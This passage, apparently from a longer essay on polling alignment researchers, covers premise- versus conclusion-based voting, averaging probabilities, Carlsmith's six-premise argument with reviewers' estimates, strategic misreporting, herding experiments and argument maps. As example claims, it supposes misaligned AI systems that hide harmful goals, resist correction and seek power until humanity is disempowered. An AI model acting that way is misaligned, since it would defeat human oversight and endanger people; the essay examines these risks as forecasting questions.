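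The premise-based procedure requires agreement about which claims are the premises. List and Pettit point out that nothing about a claim marks it as a premise, and that people can reason in either direction. One researcher may start from harmful goals and failed correction and conclude that a catastrophe is coming. Another may start from the long record of failed doom predictions, feel sure that no catastrophe is coming, and conclude that one of the premises must be wrong. Many of the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study seem to have reasoned in roughly this second way. Counting votes only on the premises means assuming that the first researcher's method is the right one.

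Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, asked which procedure is more likely to reach the truth, assuming that there is one. They set out their model in a shorter version, *Democracy and Argument*. The model has two premises, each true with probability $q$, and an odd number of voters who judge each premise correctly with probability $p$. All of these events are independent. Condorcet's jury theorem then gives the probability that the majority is right about each premise, from which we can calculate how likely each procedure is to reach the truth.

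When each premise is true half the time, their formulas give these chances of a correct verdict on the conclusion:

| Voters | Each voter's accuracy on a premise | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 71% | 73% |
| 101 | 60% | 98% | 75% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 89% |
| 101 | 80% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

A vote on the conclusion can fail badly, as the second row shows. If both premises are true, a voter with 60% accuracy recognises both only 36% of the time, so a large group of such voters will almost always reject the conclusion. The conclusion vote still scores 75% because the conclusion is false three-quarters of the time. If a catastrophe really is coming, which is the case that matters most here, the conclusion vote would detect it about 0.2% of the time and the premise votes about 96% of the time. Once voters are right about each premise more than about 71%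 of the time, a large group reaches the truth by either procedure.

The conclusion-based procedure does better when the group is small, its members are not very reliable, and the premises are unlikely to be true. With three voters at 60% accuracy and premises that are each true 10% of the time, it is right 91% of the time, against 85% for the premise-based procedure. The advantage comes from voters who are right for the wrong reasons. If only one premise is true, a voter who accepts a false one instead still correctly rejects the conclusion.

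If the group also has to be right about the premises, the premise-based procedure always does at least as well. When a single majority judges both premises correctly, each premise has a correct majority, but the correct majorities on the two premises can also consist of different people. This is a good argument for claim-level voting, since its purpose is to record reasons.

The comparison depends heavily on the assumption that voters do better than chance. Suppose researchers are right about each premise only 40% of the time, perhaps because they have all read the same misleading evidence. If each premise is true half the time, a group of 101 would reach the right conclusion only half the time with the premise-based procedure, but 75% of the time with a direct vote. The model also treats a missed catastrophe and a false alarm as equally bad, and Bovens and Rabinowicz list the harm from different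 errors among the questions they left open.

### The same problem with probabilities

Researchers rarely think in plain yes-or-no terms, and the theorem does not cover degrees of confidence. But averaging probabilities creates a similar problem. Suppose one researcher gives harmful goals a probability of 0.9 and failed correction 0.1, and a second gives them 0.1 and 0.9. If both treat the premises as independent, each puts the chance of a catastrophe at $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. Averaging their conclusions gives 0.09, but averaging their premises first gives 0.5 for each premise and $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ for a catastrophe, nearly three times what either researcher believes.

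If one researcher in the second pair instead assigns 0.9 to both premises and the other assigns 0.1 to both, the average for each premise is still 0.5, and multiplying those averages still gives 0.25. But these two researchers put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.81 and 0.01, for an average of 0.41. A poll that published only the average for each claim would report the same figures for both pairs.

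The difference between the two methods equals the covariance of the voters' answers, which measures whether people who give a high number for one premise also tend to give a high number for the other:

$$\overline{xy} = \bar{x}\,\bar{y} + \mathrm{cov}(x,y)$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are each person's probabilities for the two premises, and a bar marks an average. The covariance is −0.16 for the first pair and +0.16 for the second. Using geometric means instead of ordinary averages would remove the conflict, because the order of multiplying and averaging would no longer matter. But the group would then give both each premise and its denial a probability of 0.3, which is also incoherent because the two should sum to 1.

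Probabilities also cast doubt on List and Pettit's assumption that each individual's judgments are deductively closed. Many people will vote "yes" on a claim if they think it more likely than not. Someone who gives two independent premises 60% each gives both together only 36%, and so can reasonably vote for each premise and against the conclusion that both are true. Ballots that accept the premises and reject the conclusion may therefore come from careful people as well as confused ones, and asking for probabilities would distinguish the two.

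### Carlsmith's six premises

There is a real set of such probabilities for one of the best-known arguments about AI risk. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the case for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. They concern AI systems that can outperform people at important tasks, plan, and understand how power works in the world:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems.
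2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned ones than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the misaligned ones will seek power in ways that do enormous damage, over $1 trillion in total.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so multiplying them gives the probability that all six premises are true. Carlsmith's original numbers were 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

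Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, asked outside reviewers for their own numbers. Nine gave a figure for every premise:

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
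| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Mean | 62% | 67% | 52% | 58% | 53% | 84% | 11% |
| Median | 65% | 80% | 65% | 63% | 50% | 90% | 3.5% |

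The last column gives the product of each reviewer's six answers, and its two bottom entries are the mean (11%) and median (3.5%) of those products. Multiplying the six means instead gives 5.6%, about half the mean of the products. Multiplying the six medians gives 9.6%, nearly three times the median of the products. The same nine people's answers therefore yield a risk anywhere from 3.5% to 11%, depending on the order of operations and the kind of average.

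The means behave this way because reviewers who were more worried about one premise tended to be more worried about the others, as with the second pair of imaginary researchers. Another problem with averaging conditional probabilities is that it ignores how likely each reviewer thought the earlier premises were. Aschenbrenner thought it only 25% likely that such systems would be possible by 2070, yet his estimates count as much as anyone else's in the averages for premises 2 to 6. Averaging the final products in effect gives more weight on the later premises to reviewers who think the earlier ones likely.

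If a probability above 50% counts as a yes vote, these numbers come close to the doctrinal paradox. For every premise except the fifth, a majority of the nine gave a probability above 50%. On the fifth, four did and two gave exactly 50%. But nobody's probabilities multiply to more than 50%.

The separate answers are still worth having because they show where people disagree. The anonymous engineer was slightly more convinced than Kokotajlo that alignment would be hard, at 80% against 75%, but gave the conclusion a probability of 2.3%, against Kokotajlo's 44%. The largest part of the difference comes from premise 4. If the engineer had given it Kokotajlo's 90% instead of 10%, the engineer's total would have been about 20%, and most of the remaining gap comes from premises 2 and 6. On premise 4, the engineer expected early accidents to serve as warnings and lead to corrections, while Kokotajlo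 saw many ways suitable warnings might never come. A vote on the difficulty of alignment would have missed their disagreement, and a vote on the conclusion would have recorded it without the reason.

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same questions to superforecasters. As of May 2023, their median answers were higher than Carlsmith's on the first three premises and much lower on the last three. The medians multiply to about 0.2%, but the superforecasters' median for all six premises together was 1%. Their median on premise 6 was 40%, against Carlsmith's 95%. This difference is partly a disagreement about ethics, since people who agree about what AI will do can still disagree about whether losing power to it would be a catastrophe.

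### Does splitting an argument bias the answer?

Some critics think the six-step method itself biases the answer downward. *Multiple-Stage Fallacy* illustrates this with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March, Trump had passed four. Silver's estimates implied a 25% chance that Trump would pass the other two, while prediction markets put it at 75%. A low forecast in August may have been reasonable. Silver more likely erred by not seeing that if Trump passed four stages, something in Silver's picture of the race must have been wrong, and the last two would then be much easier.

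Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied this to Carlsmith's argument in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain give each step about 50%, so the conclusion of an $n$-step argument gets a probability near $1/2^n$, whatever the topic. This is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Soares was on guard against this effect, but it still lowered his own estimate from 77% with three steps to about 69% with six.

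The bias can also favour the other side. Soares offered an argument that humanity will survive until 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and competently. Assigning these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Whoever chooses whether to split up the case for catastrophe or for survival therefore has considerable influence over the result.

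Carlsmith accepted part of this. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* says that the number of premises may affect the answer, and that its estimates are lower bounds, since a catastrophe could happen even if some premise is false. But in a comment under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith argued that leaving a claim whole can hide how many conditions it depends on. Some events do require several unlikely things to happen, such as being struck by lightning just after winning the lottery. Carlsmith also doubted that survival requires all three of Soares's conditions, since an unprepared world might get lucky.

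Carlsmith is right that claims should still be split. If the steps are real, a person who never considers them separately will probably miss some. The sensible precaution is to also ask each person for the overall probability and compare it with the product. Kokotajlo put the overall probability at 65%, well above the product of 44%. The difference could reflect routes to catastrophe that bypass some of the premises, or a feeling that the individual numbers were too cautious. Pollsters could ask a follow-up question to find out which. A poll that reported only the product would not show this difference.

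### Reasons to misreport a premise

Dietrich and List asked what happens when voters misreport their judgments to influence the result. Suppose Ines, Omar and Ruth use the premise-based procedure, and Ruth cares only about the group's verdict on catastrophe. If all three vote honestly, both premises pass and the group predicts a catastrophe, which Ruth thinks is wrong. If Ruth instead votes against "correction fails", even though she believes it, that premise loses two to one and the group reaches the conclusion she considers correct. Omar can do the same by voting against "harmful goals".

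If they both do it, the record will show two-thirds of the group rejecting each premise, when two-thirds actually accepts each. The verdict on catastrophe will be the same as if the group had voted on it directly. Dietrich and List proved more generally that when voters care only about the conclusion and vote strategically, the two procedures can be expected to give the same verdict. This is reassuring for a committee but very bad for a survey of reasons, because the data on the premises is worthless even though the verdict is unaffected.

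Dietrich and List call a rule strategy-proof if no voter can get a result they prefer by misreporting their judgments, so whether a rule is strategy-proof depends on what the voters want. Under the conclusion-based procedure, neither Omar nor Ruth can gain by lying. Premise-based voting is also strategy-proof if the voters are "reason-oriented", meaning that they want the group to be right about the premises and don't mind which conclusion follows.

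Dietrich and List also study whether a rule can be manipulated, regardless of whether anyone wants to manipulate it. A rule cannot be manipulated if the verdict on each claim depends only on votes on that claim and extra support never turns acceptance into rejection. Separate majority votes meet both conditions, but their verdicts can contradict one another. Dietrich and List proved that, for claims as closely linked as those in the example, a rule must let one person decide everything if it is to prevent manipulation, always give a complete and consistent set of verdicts, and allow each claim to be accepted or rejected.

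It isn't clear which kind of voter alignment researchers are. Most would probably say they care about the reasons. But a funder may read a poll as advice on where to send money, and a government may read it as a case for regulation. Dietrich and List describe an oil company owner who believes that carbon emissions warm the planet but wants the group to deny it, because a tax depends on the verdict. An employee of an AI company could be in a similar position when voting on a claim about the dangers of the company's products. Such a voter has a reason to misreport their beliefs under any procedure, including a direct vote on the conclusion.

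### Changing the result through the list of claims

The person who writes the claims can change the result even if everybody votes honestly. The following example is adapted from an abstract one by Bovens and Rabinowicz. Suppose an AI would pursue harmful goals either because its training went wrong or because somebody gave it those goals on purpose, and correction would fail either because the AI hides its goals or because competing companies won't slow down. One voter expects bad training and hidden goals, a second expects deliberate misuse and competition, and a third expects none of these.

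If the three voters vote on the four detailed claims, each claim fails by two to one, and the premise-based verdict is that there will be no catastrophe. If they vote on the two broader claims, that an AI would pursue harmful goals and that correction would fail, both pass by two to one and the verdict is reversed, even though nobody has changed their mind or lied. A direct vote on whether there will be a catastrophe would not depend on the level of detail of the claims, and the first two voters would vote yes.

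A designer could lower the estimated risk by asking separately about many specific dangers, or by dividing one route to catastrophe into many steps and multiplying their probabilities. Using broad claims, or dividing a route to survival into many steps instead, could raise the estimate. An honest designer also has to choose a level of detail, usually without knowing which side it will favour. Several people with opposing views could each write a version of the argument, and the spread between the results would show how much the estimate depends on the wording.

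### A map without a group verdict

A good reply to much of this is that a map of opinion doesn't need to give the group's verdict. List and Pettit had in mind courts, committees, political parties and other bodies that have to take a position and defend it, and alignment researchers are not such a body. If two-thirds of them accept the first premise, two-thirds accept the second and one-third accept both, those facts about individual researchers are consistent. A contradiction appears only if someone treats each majority view as a belief of the field as a whole.

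The impossibility theorem is therefore not an objection to claim-level voting, because it applies to group judgments and a map contains none. Researchers can vote on both the premises and the conclusion, so nobody has to choose between the two procedures. If the organisers never calculate a conclusion from the premise totals, Ruth can no longer change the verdict on catastrophe by voting against a premise she accepts.

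Voting on single claims doesn't stop readers from combining the results themselves. A journalist who sees majorities for "harmful goals" and "correction fails" will probably report that most researchers expect a catastrophe. The organisers can make this harder by publishing, next to the results for the two premises, the number of people who accept both and the result of a direct vote on the conclusion. If people give probabilities instead, the organisers can publish the average for each claim alongside the spread of people's overall estimates and the spread of the products each person's own probabilities give.

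To count how many people accept several linked claims together, the same people have to answer every linked question, and the organisers have to keep each person's answers together. Forum polls let readers skip statements, so the people who form a majority on one premise may not have voted on the other. The DeepMind team's tables don't allow joint counts either, because each row was sorted separately to protect the respondents. Publishing only the joint counts would be a reasonable compromise, since full voting patterns reveal more about individuals. Six yes-or-no claims allow 64 patterns, and in a group of about 100, many people would have a unique pattern that a colleague might recognise.

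Leaving out the verdict doesn't settle who should write the claims, and voters may still care about the published percentages. Someone who wants "alignment is hard" to look like a consensus can still vote for it without believing it. Leaving out the verdict also doesn't help a funder who has to decide whether to pay for work on correcting AI systems. The funder must still combine the answers somehow, and then faces all the difficulties of the theorem. The funder could at least choose the rule for combining them before seeing the votes, so that nobody could pick the rule that gave the answer they wanted.

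## Experiments on seeing other people's votes

All these ways of combining votes work less well if voters copy one another. When researchers can see the running totals, some will vote with the majority, and the totals will overstate how much they agree. Copying also makes agreement weaker evidence that a claim is true. Several large experiments have measured how much people change their ratings, choices and estimates when they can see other people's.

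### What independence is worth

Condorcet's jury theorem describes the best case, in which votes are independent. If an odd number $n$ of people vote and each is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

When $p$ is above one half, large groups do well because independent errors tend to cancel out. Errors that voters share don't cancel, and a simple formula shows how much this costs. If each vote has variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $n$ independent votes has variance $\sigma^2/n$. If every pair of votes has correlation $r$, the variance rises to $\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1+(n-1)r\big)$. A smaller number of independent votes would have the same variance, and this is the effective number of votes:

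$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, trace the formula to the statistician Leslie Kish. It gives these effective numbers:

| Votes cast | $r=0.02$ | $r=0.1$ | $r=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 19 | 7.7 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 34 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 48 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| No limit | 50 | 10 | 3.3 |

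With a correlation of 0.1, 100 votes are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and no number of votes is equivalent to more than $1/r$, or ten. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of these 100 is right about 73% of the time, compared with 98% for 101 independent voters. In the earlier example of 101 voters who copy three opinion leaders, the average correlation is about 0.33 and the effective number is three, matching the number of leaders.

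Experts can easily be this similar. According to INSEAD Knowledge, ten similar experts may provide as much information as two or three independent sources, which implies a correlation between about 0.26 and 0.44. Cooke and Kallen checked whether the experts in one study had guessed above or below the true values, and found that all the experts' errors were positively correlated. No such figure seems to exist for alignment researchers, and for most of their claims nobody can calculate one yet, because measuring shared errors requires knowing the right answers.

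Correlation between advisers makes their unanimity especially unreliable. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If 14 advisers are independent, they are unanimously wrong about once in 20 million questions. This rises to about once in 2,000 questions when the hidden scores behind their answers have a correlation of 0.2, and to about once in 67 when the correlation is 0.5.

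### Shared reading

Hiding the totals removes only one source of correlation between votes, since voters who share misleading evidence can still all be wrong. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) shows that as such a jury grows, its chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence points to the truth.

Suppose the literature on an alignment question points to the truth with probability 0.8, and each researcher interprets it correctly with probability 0.7. A researcher can also be right by misreading misleading evidence, so each is right with probability $0.8\times0.7+0.2\times0.3=0.62$. By Condorcet's theorem, the majority of a large enough group of independent voters with this accuracy would almost certainly be right. But the majority of a large group of these researchers would be right only 80% of the time. The correlation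 between any two of their votes is about 0.11, even if they have never met or seen a vote total.

Shared training can have a much stronger effect, and AI systems are an extreme case. Bertalanič and Fortuna gave difficult multiple-choice questions to teams of copies of one language model. Before the copies communicated, their agreement was 0.97 on a scale where 1 means identical answers. On open-ended maths problems, agreement rose from 0.51 to 0.78 once the copies could see one another's answers. Thirty copies that debated these problems produced as much variety in their answers as about 1.8 independent copies would, while thirty that revised their answers alone produced as much as about six would. Mixing different models was the only change that reliably raised the limit on variety. Alignment researchers are far more varied than copies of a model, but many learned the subject from the same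 posts and the same few mentors.

Trying to remove all of this correlation would be a mistake. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue that voters' independence and their competence are in fundamental tension. A researcher who had avoided everyone else's work would be independent but probably not competent enough for their vote to be useful.

How much shared reading matters also depends on what the vote is for. If 80 of 100 researchers believe a claim because they all read the same paper, a map of opinion should still record 80%. The shared source matters only to someone who treats the 80% as evidence that the claim is true. Copying a visible total is worse because it also distorts the map, which then includes votes that some people would not have cast on their own.

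### One planted vote

The best evidence on visible vote totals comes from *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013), a randomised experiment on a news site where readers rated one another's comments. The experiment ran for five months and covered 101,281 comments. The researchers gave some new comments an artificial upvote and others an artificial downvote, and left a control group alone. This let them separate the effect of a visible rating from that of a comment's quality, which isn't possible with an ordinary voting record.

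The first person to see a comment with a planted upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than the first viewer of a control comment. For example, if 5% of first viewers would normally upvote a comment, about 6.6% would do so after a planted upvote. The effect accumulated, and these comments ended with ratings 25% higher on average. Planted downvotes had no such lasting effect. In *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor explained that some users followed the false downvote while others corrected it, so the two responses cancelled out.

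Part of the increase came from attention, since planted votes of either kind led more people to vote. But the researchers followed the same users over time and found that the share of upvotes changed within groups of similar users, so they concluded that people's opinions had changed too. On a claim poll that reports percentages, only a change in the share matters much, while higher turnout would also inflate a karma total.

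The effect varied by topic. MIT News reported positive herding on politics, culture and society, and business, but not on economics, IT, fun or general news. The economist Matthew Jackson asked whether the difference came from how subjective or how emotional an issue is. If so, a claim about whether an interpretability method works might attract little herding and a claim about whether to pause AI development much more, but this is a guess that the experiment can't confirm.

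The sociologist Duncan Watts wondered whether the bias towards upvotes was specific to the site. LessWrong and the EA Forum also get mostly upvotes, so they may well have the same bias. *Meta*, a LessWrong post about the experiment, points out that the news site did not sort comments by popularity. Herding should be worse on a forum that does, because each upvote also brings the comment more readers.

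In 2012, the writer Gwern and a few volunteers ran a small experiment on LessWrong. After publishing a post, they tossed a coin to decide whether a second account run by Gwern would add a positive or negative comment. The comment began "Upvoted" or "Downvoted" and gave a stock reason, such as "not enough math". *LW anchoring experiment* reports that after a month, the eight posts with a positive comment averaged 44 karma points and the nine with a negative comment averaged 21.

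Gwern estimated the difference at about 22 points, with a 95% interval from −11 to 55. Replacing one very popular post's score of 120 with the average of the other seven reduced the difference to 12.5, and the interval still included zero. If the true difference is about 12.5, detecting it reliably would take around 70 posts, four times as many as Gwern had, so the result is only suggestive. The experiment also tested comments about voting, which may affect voters differently from a vote count alone. In the chat that led to the experiment, one user admitted to sometimes wanting to upvote a post because others had.

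### The same songs in eight worlds

Visible choices can also make a group look more united than it is. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, to listen to songs by unknown bands. Participants could rate and download each song. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group at random into eight "worlds" with separate download counts, all starting at zero.

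In all eight worlds, the gap between popular and unpopular songs was wider than among people who chose without seeing the counts. The most popular songs also differed from world to world. The best songs, as judged by the people who chose independently, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. Someone who saw only one world, as observers of LessWrong and the EA Forum do, would have found a clear consensus about which songs were good and could not have known that people in another world had settled on different ones.

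The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, each participant saw the songs arranged randomly. The second time, participants who could see the download counts saw the songs in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. Success became more unequal and less predictable. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, reversed the displayed popularity of the songs, and for most songs the false popularity became real over time.

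Sensible people can produce the same pattern on questions of fact. Suppose voters decide one after another, each with private evidence that is right 60% of the time and a view of all earlier votes. If the first two votes agree, the third voter should follow them even with contrary evidence, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Every later voter is in the same position, so all the remaining votes agree. If the first two disagree, they cancel out and the process starts again with the next pair. Both votes in a pair are right with probability 0.36 and both are wrong with probability 0.16, so the final consensus is right with probability $0.36/(0.36+0.16)$, or about 69%. A vote of 98 to 2 reached this way is about as reliable as the majority vote of five people voting in secret.

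*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) tested whether influence makes a group less accurate, which the song experiment couldn't do because music has no right answers. In groups of 12, 144 students in Zurich estimated six facts, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. They answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. For some questions they saw the group's average or everyone's estimates between rounds, and for others they saw neither.

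When students could see other people's estimates, their own estimates drew much closer together and they grew more confident, but the group did not become significantly more accurate. The true answer was more often near the edge of the group's range or outside it. A government consulting such a group would hear experts agree more closely and more confidently on an estimate about as accurate as their first guesses.

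### When influence helps

*The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) reports a more encouraging result. Participants estimated quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar, first alone and then twice more after seeing other people's answers. In the decentralised groups, each of 40 people was connected to four others and saw their average answer. In the centralised groups, one person was connected to all the rest, who could see only that person's answer.

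The error of the decentralised groups' average fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations, with decreases in 12 of the 13 groups. Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?* reports that influence made estimates less accurate in centralised groups.

The disagreement with the Zurich experiment is smaller than it looks. Lorenz and colleagues had only 24 group answers for each condition, so they could have missed an improvement of about a tenth, the size Becker and colleagues found. The Zurich groups' error did fall slightly, mostly when students saw the average. Most people guessed too low and a few guessed far too high, which raised the average. For instance, the average first guess at the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006 was 838, while the median was 170 and the true number was 198. Seeing a high average could pull low guesses up towards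 the truth. Becker and colleagues also expected the median to move towards the average in many of their groups.

Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants to explain such conflicts. Equal influence worked better when first estimates were spread fairly evenly around the middle, but unequal influence worked better when a few people had guessed extremely high, because a plain average gives those guesses too much weight. The analysis covers only numerical estimates of positive quantities, so it doesn't apply directly to yes-or-no claims, though it may apply to estimates of the risk from AI. The final estimates in the Forecasting Research Institute's exchange ran from 0.0001% to 55%, and a plain average of those would depend mostly on the highest estimates.

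In another large experiment, people predicted a value after seeing a chart of other people's predictions. *Large-Scale Experiment on the Importance of Social Learning and Unimodality* (2017) reports that the benefit of seeing the chart depended strongly on whether it had one clear peak. Votes on contested alignment claims often don't have one clear peak. CaML's forum voters split into two camps on whether the field neglects non-human suffering, and seeing a chart of their votes would have encouraged newcomers to join a side.

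Even in decentralised groups, where accuracy improved, agreement grew much more than accuracy did. The spread of individual answers fell from 0.96 to 0.55 standard deviations, or by 43%, while the group's error fell by 11%. A reader who took the narrower spread as a sign of accuracy would have greatly overestimated how much the participants had learned.

### Reviewers at a machine-learning conference

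Most of these participants were students, teenagers or people recruited online. Researchers who review papers have more expertise and form their opinions more carefully, and some of them work on alignment. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on 1,544 papers at ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers first submitted scores without seeing one another's reviews. The organisers then asked the most favourable reviewer to start the discussion for a random half of the papers, and the least favourable reviewer to start it for the other half.

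The request worked, with first speakers having given an average score of 4.03 out of 6 in one group and 2.76 in the other. The conference accepted 21% of the papers whose discussion opened favourably and 25% of the others. That difference could easily be chance, and herding, in which reviewers follow the first speaker, would have produced the opposite. Average scores barely moved in either group.

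Reviewers still converged, with the spread of scores on a paper falling by about a fifth in both groups as people with extreme scores moved towards the average. Some of this was probably learning, since reviewers also read the authors' replies. But in a study by Hofer and colleagues, which Stelmakh and colleagues review, pairs of reviewers judged the quality of medical care, and discussion increased agreement within each pair but not between pairs. If discussion had led the reviewers to the right answers, different pairs should have come closer together too. Stelmakh and colleagues also cite a randomised study by Teplitskiy and colleagues in which other people's opinions strongly influenced experts' evaluations. Experts therefore seem somewhat protected against following whoever speaks first, but much less protected against moving towards the group's opinion.

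Earlier experiments had found that the first proposal predicts a group's decision better than the members' private opinions do. In some of those experiments, the first speakers had chosen to speak first, so they may simply have been more assertive. The ICML reviewers had also committed to a score in writing before anyone spoke, which forum voters usually haven't done.

### Fewer votes, known names and early claims

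Claim-level voting spreads the same readers over more questions, so each total stays small for longer. One more vote moves the displayed share from 50% to 60% when a claim has two votes on each side, but only to 51% when it has 20 on each side. The 2013 experiment shows that a single early vote can affect later ones, and an argument with 20 claims has 20 totals that an early vote can skew.

Having fewer votes matters less for judging whether a claim is true than for estimating what share of the field accepts it. With a correlation of 0.1 between votes, going from 100 votes per claim to 30 lowers the effective number of independent votes only from 9.2 to 7.7. But if the voters are a random sample of the field, the margin of error for the share who accept the claim rises from about 10 percentage points to about 18.

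Showing voters' names probably adds to the herding. Muchnik and colleagues found that the effect depended on whether people saw the opinions of friends or enemies. A famous researcher whose vote everyone can see is in much the same position as the person at the centre of Becker's centralised groups. Karge (2026) shows in *Bridging Dependence* how to translate models of opinion leaders into correlations. In a simple case, each of 100 voters has a 30% chance of copying one leader and otherwise decides independently, with the same accuracy as the leader. The correlation between any two voters is then $0.3^2=0.09$, and the 100 votes together are worth about ten independent ones. If the chance of copying rises to 50%, they are worth about four.

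The EA Forum made poll votes public because it expected people to take them more seriously, and it may have been right. A poll could keep most of that benefit by promising to publish names only after voting closes. Voters then couldn't copy a particular person's vote, but they would still feel any pressure to avoid embarrassing an employer.

Early claims have an advantage even when voters don't copy each other. They collect votes before later ones are written, and karma can keep them at the top of a thread. In the song experiment, ranking songs by popularity made success more unequal. If a poll ranked claims by votes, readers would probably give most of their attention to the first few, and only the most persistent readers would vote on the rest.

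### Which remedies work

Researchers have tested hiding totals more thoroughly than any other remedy. The song experiment and the Zurich experiment both compared people who could see others' choices with people who couldn't, and opinions stayed more varied when those choices were hidden. Neither experiment involved researchers voting on claims, but it's hard to see why hiding totals would make a record of people's own opinions worse. Members of the chat behind Gwern's experiment had already suggested hiding karma from readers.

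A forum would have to reveal the totals eventually, and the obvious time is just after a person votes. Some people will then vote carelessly just to see the result, but a "skip and show me" button would prevent most of these votes. The site should also record each person's first vote separately, because anyone who can change a vote after seeing the totals can still follow the crowd. Comments should stay hidden until the totals are shown, since even the first comment could reveal that nearly everyone disagrees.

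Gathering all the claims before voting opens is sensible, and a voter in LessWrong's 2023 poll asked for this and for hidden totals. None of these experiments tested it directly, but the song experiment suggests that it isn't enough. All 48 songs were available from the start, each with zero downloads, and the worlds with visible counts still diverged. Gathering claims first removes the advantage of being written early, and showing them to each voter in a random order would remove the advantage of being at the top of the list, but neither would stop visible totals from influencing votes.

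Holding a private round before a public one has been tested in the most varied ways. It led to better estimates in Becker's decentralised groups, and to more agreement and confidence in the Zurich groups, with little or no gain in accuracy. At ICML there was no herding on the first speaker, but every paper had a private round, so the experiment can't show that the private round was the reason. CaML's private panel in 2026 was in effect a private first round.

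An organiser should publish the results of both rounds. The private round is the better measure of what researchers thought before the poll, because the second round's results are partly an effect of the poll itself. Comparing the rounds shows which claims people reconsidered after reading the arguments, and those may be the claims most worth discussing.

A forum could measure herding among its own users by showing the running totals to a random half of them. CaML's second round collected 1,444 votes. That many votes, divided evenly between the two groups, would be enough to detect an average shift of roughly half a point towards the leading side on CaML's scale from −5 to +5, or a somewhat larger shift after allowing for each person voting on many statements. The experiment would take the organisers an afternoon of programming, and it would replace a guess based on teenagers' taste in music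 with a measurement from the forum's own users.

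## Argument maps compared with ordinary discussion

A poll with hidden totals can record each researcher's opinion of each claim, but a list of claims doesn't show how the claims relate to one another. An argument map shows these relationships. Researchers have built mapping tools since the 1980s and have tested a few of them against ordinary forums. The tests provide a fair amount of evidence about how people behave when using a map and how much they enjoy it, but much less about whether a map shows more accurately who agrees.

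### How people build a shared map

Mark Klein, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, designed the Deliberatorium, a website where a large group can build one argument map together. As Klein explains in *The Medium is the Message*, a map starts with a question. People attach possible answers to the question, and arguments for and against each answer. They can also attach arguments to other arguments, list criteria for a good answer, and rate other people's posts.

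In an argument map, each post makes a single point, which has one place. On a forum, someone with an objection adds it to whatever thread they are reading, even if ten people have already made it elsewhere. On a map, they go to the claim they object to and see whether the objection is already there. The map also makes it easy to spot gaps, such as an answer that nobody has argued against.

Keeping each point in one place matters even more when people vote. If a claim appears in three places and 30 people vote on it, each copy may get only ten votes, and adding up the votes could count some people twice. But a claim often bears on several others. "AI companies will race one another" is a reason both to doubt that a voluntary pause would hold and to expect rushed safety tests. In a tree, someone has to put the claim in one place or copy it. A network can have two arrows leading from the same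 box, though a large network soon becomes hard to read.

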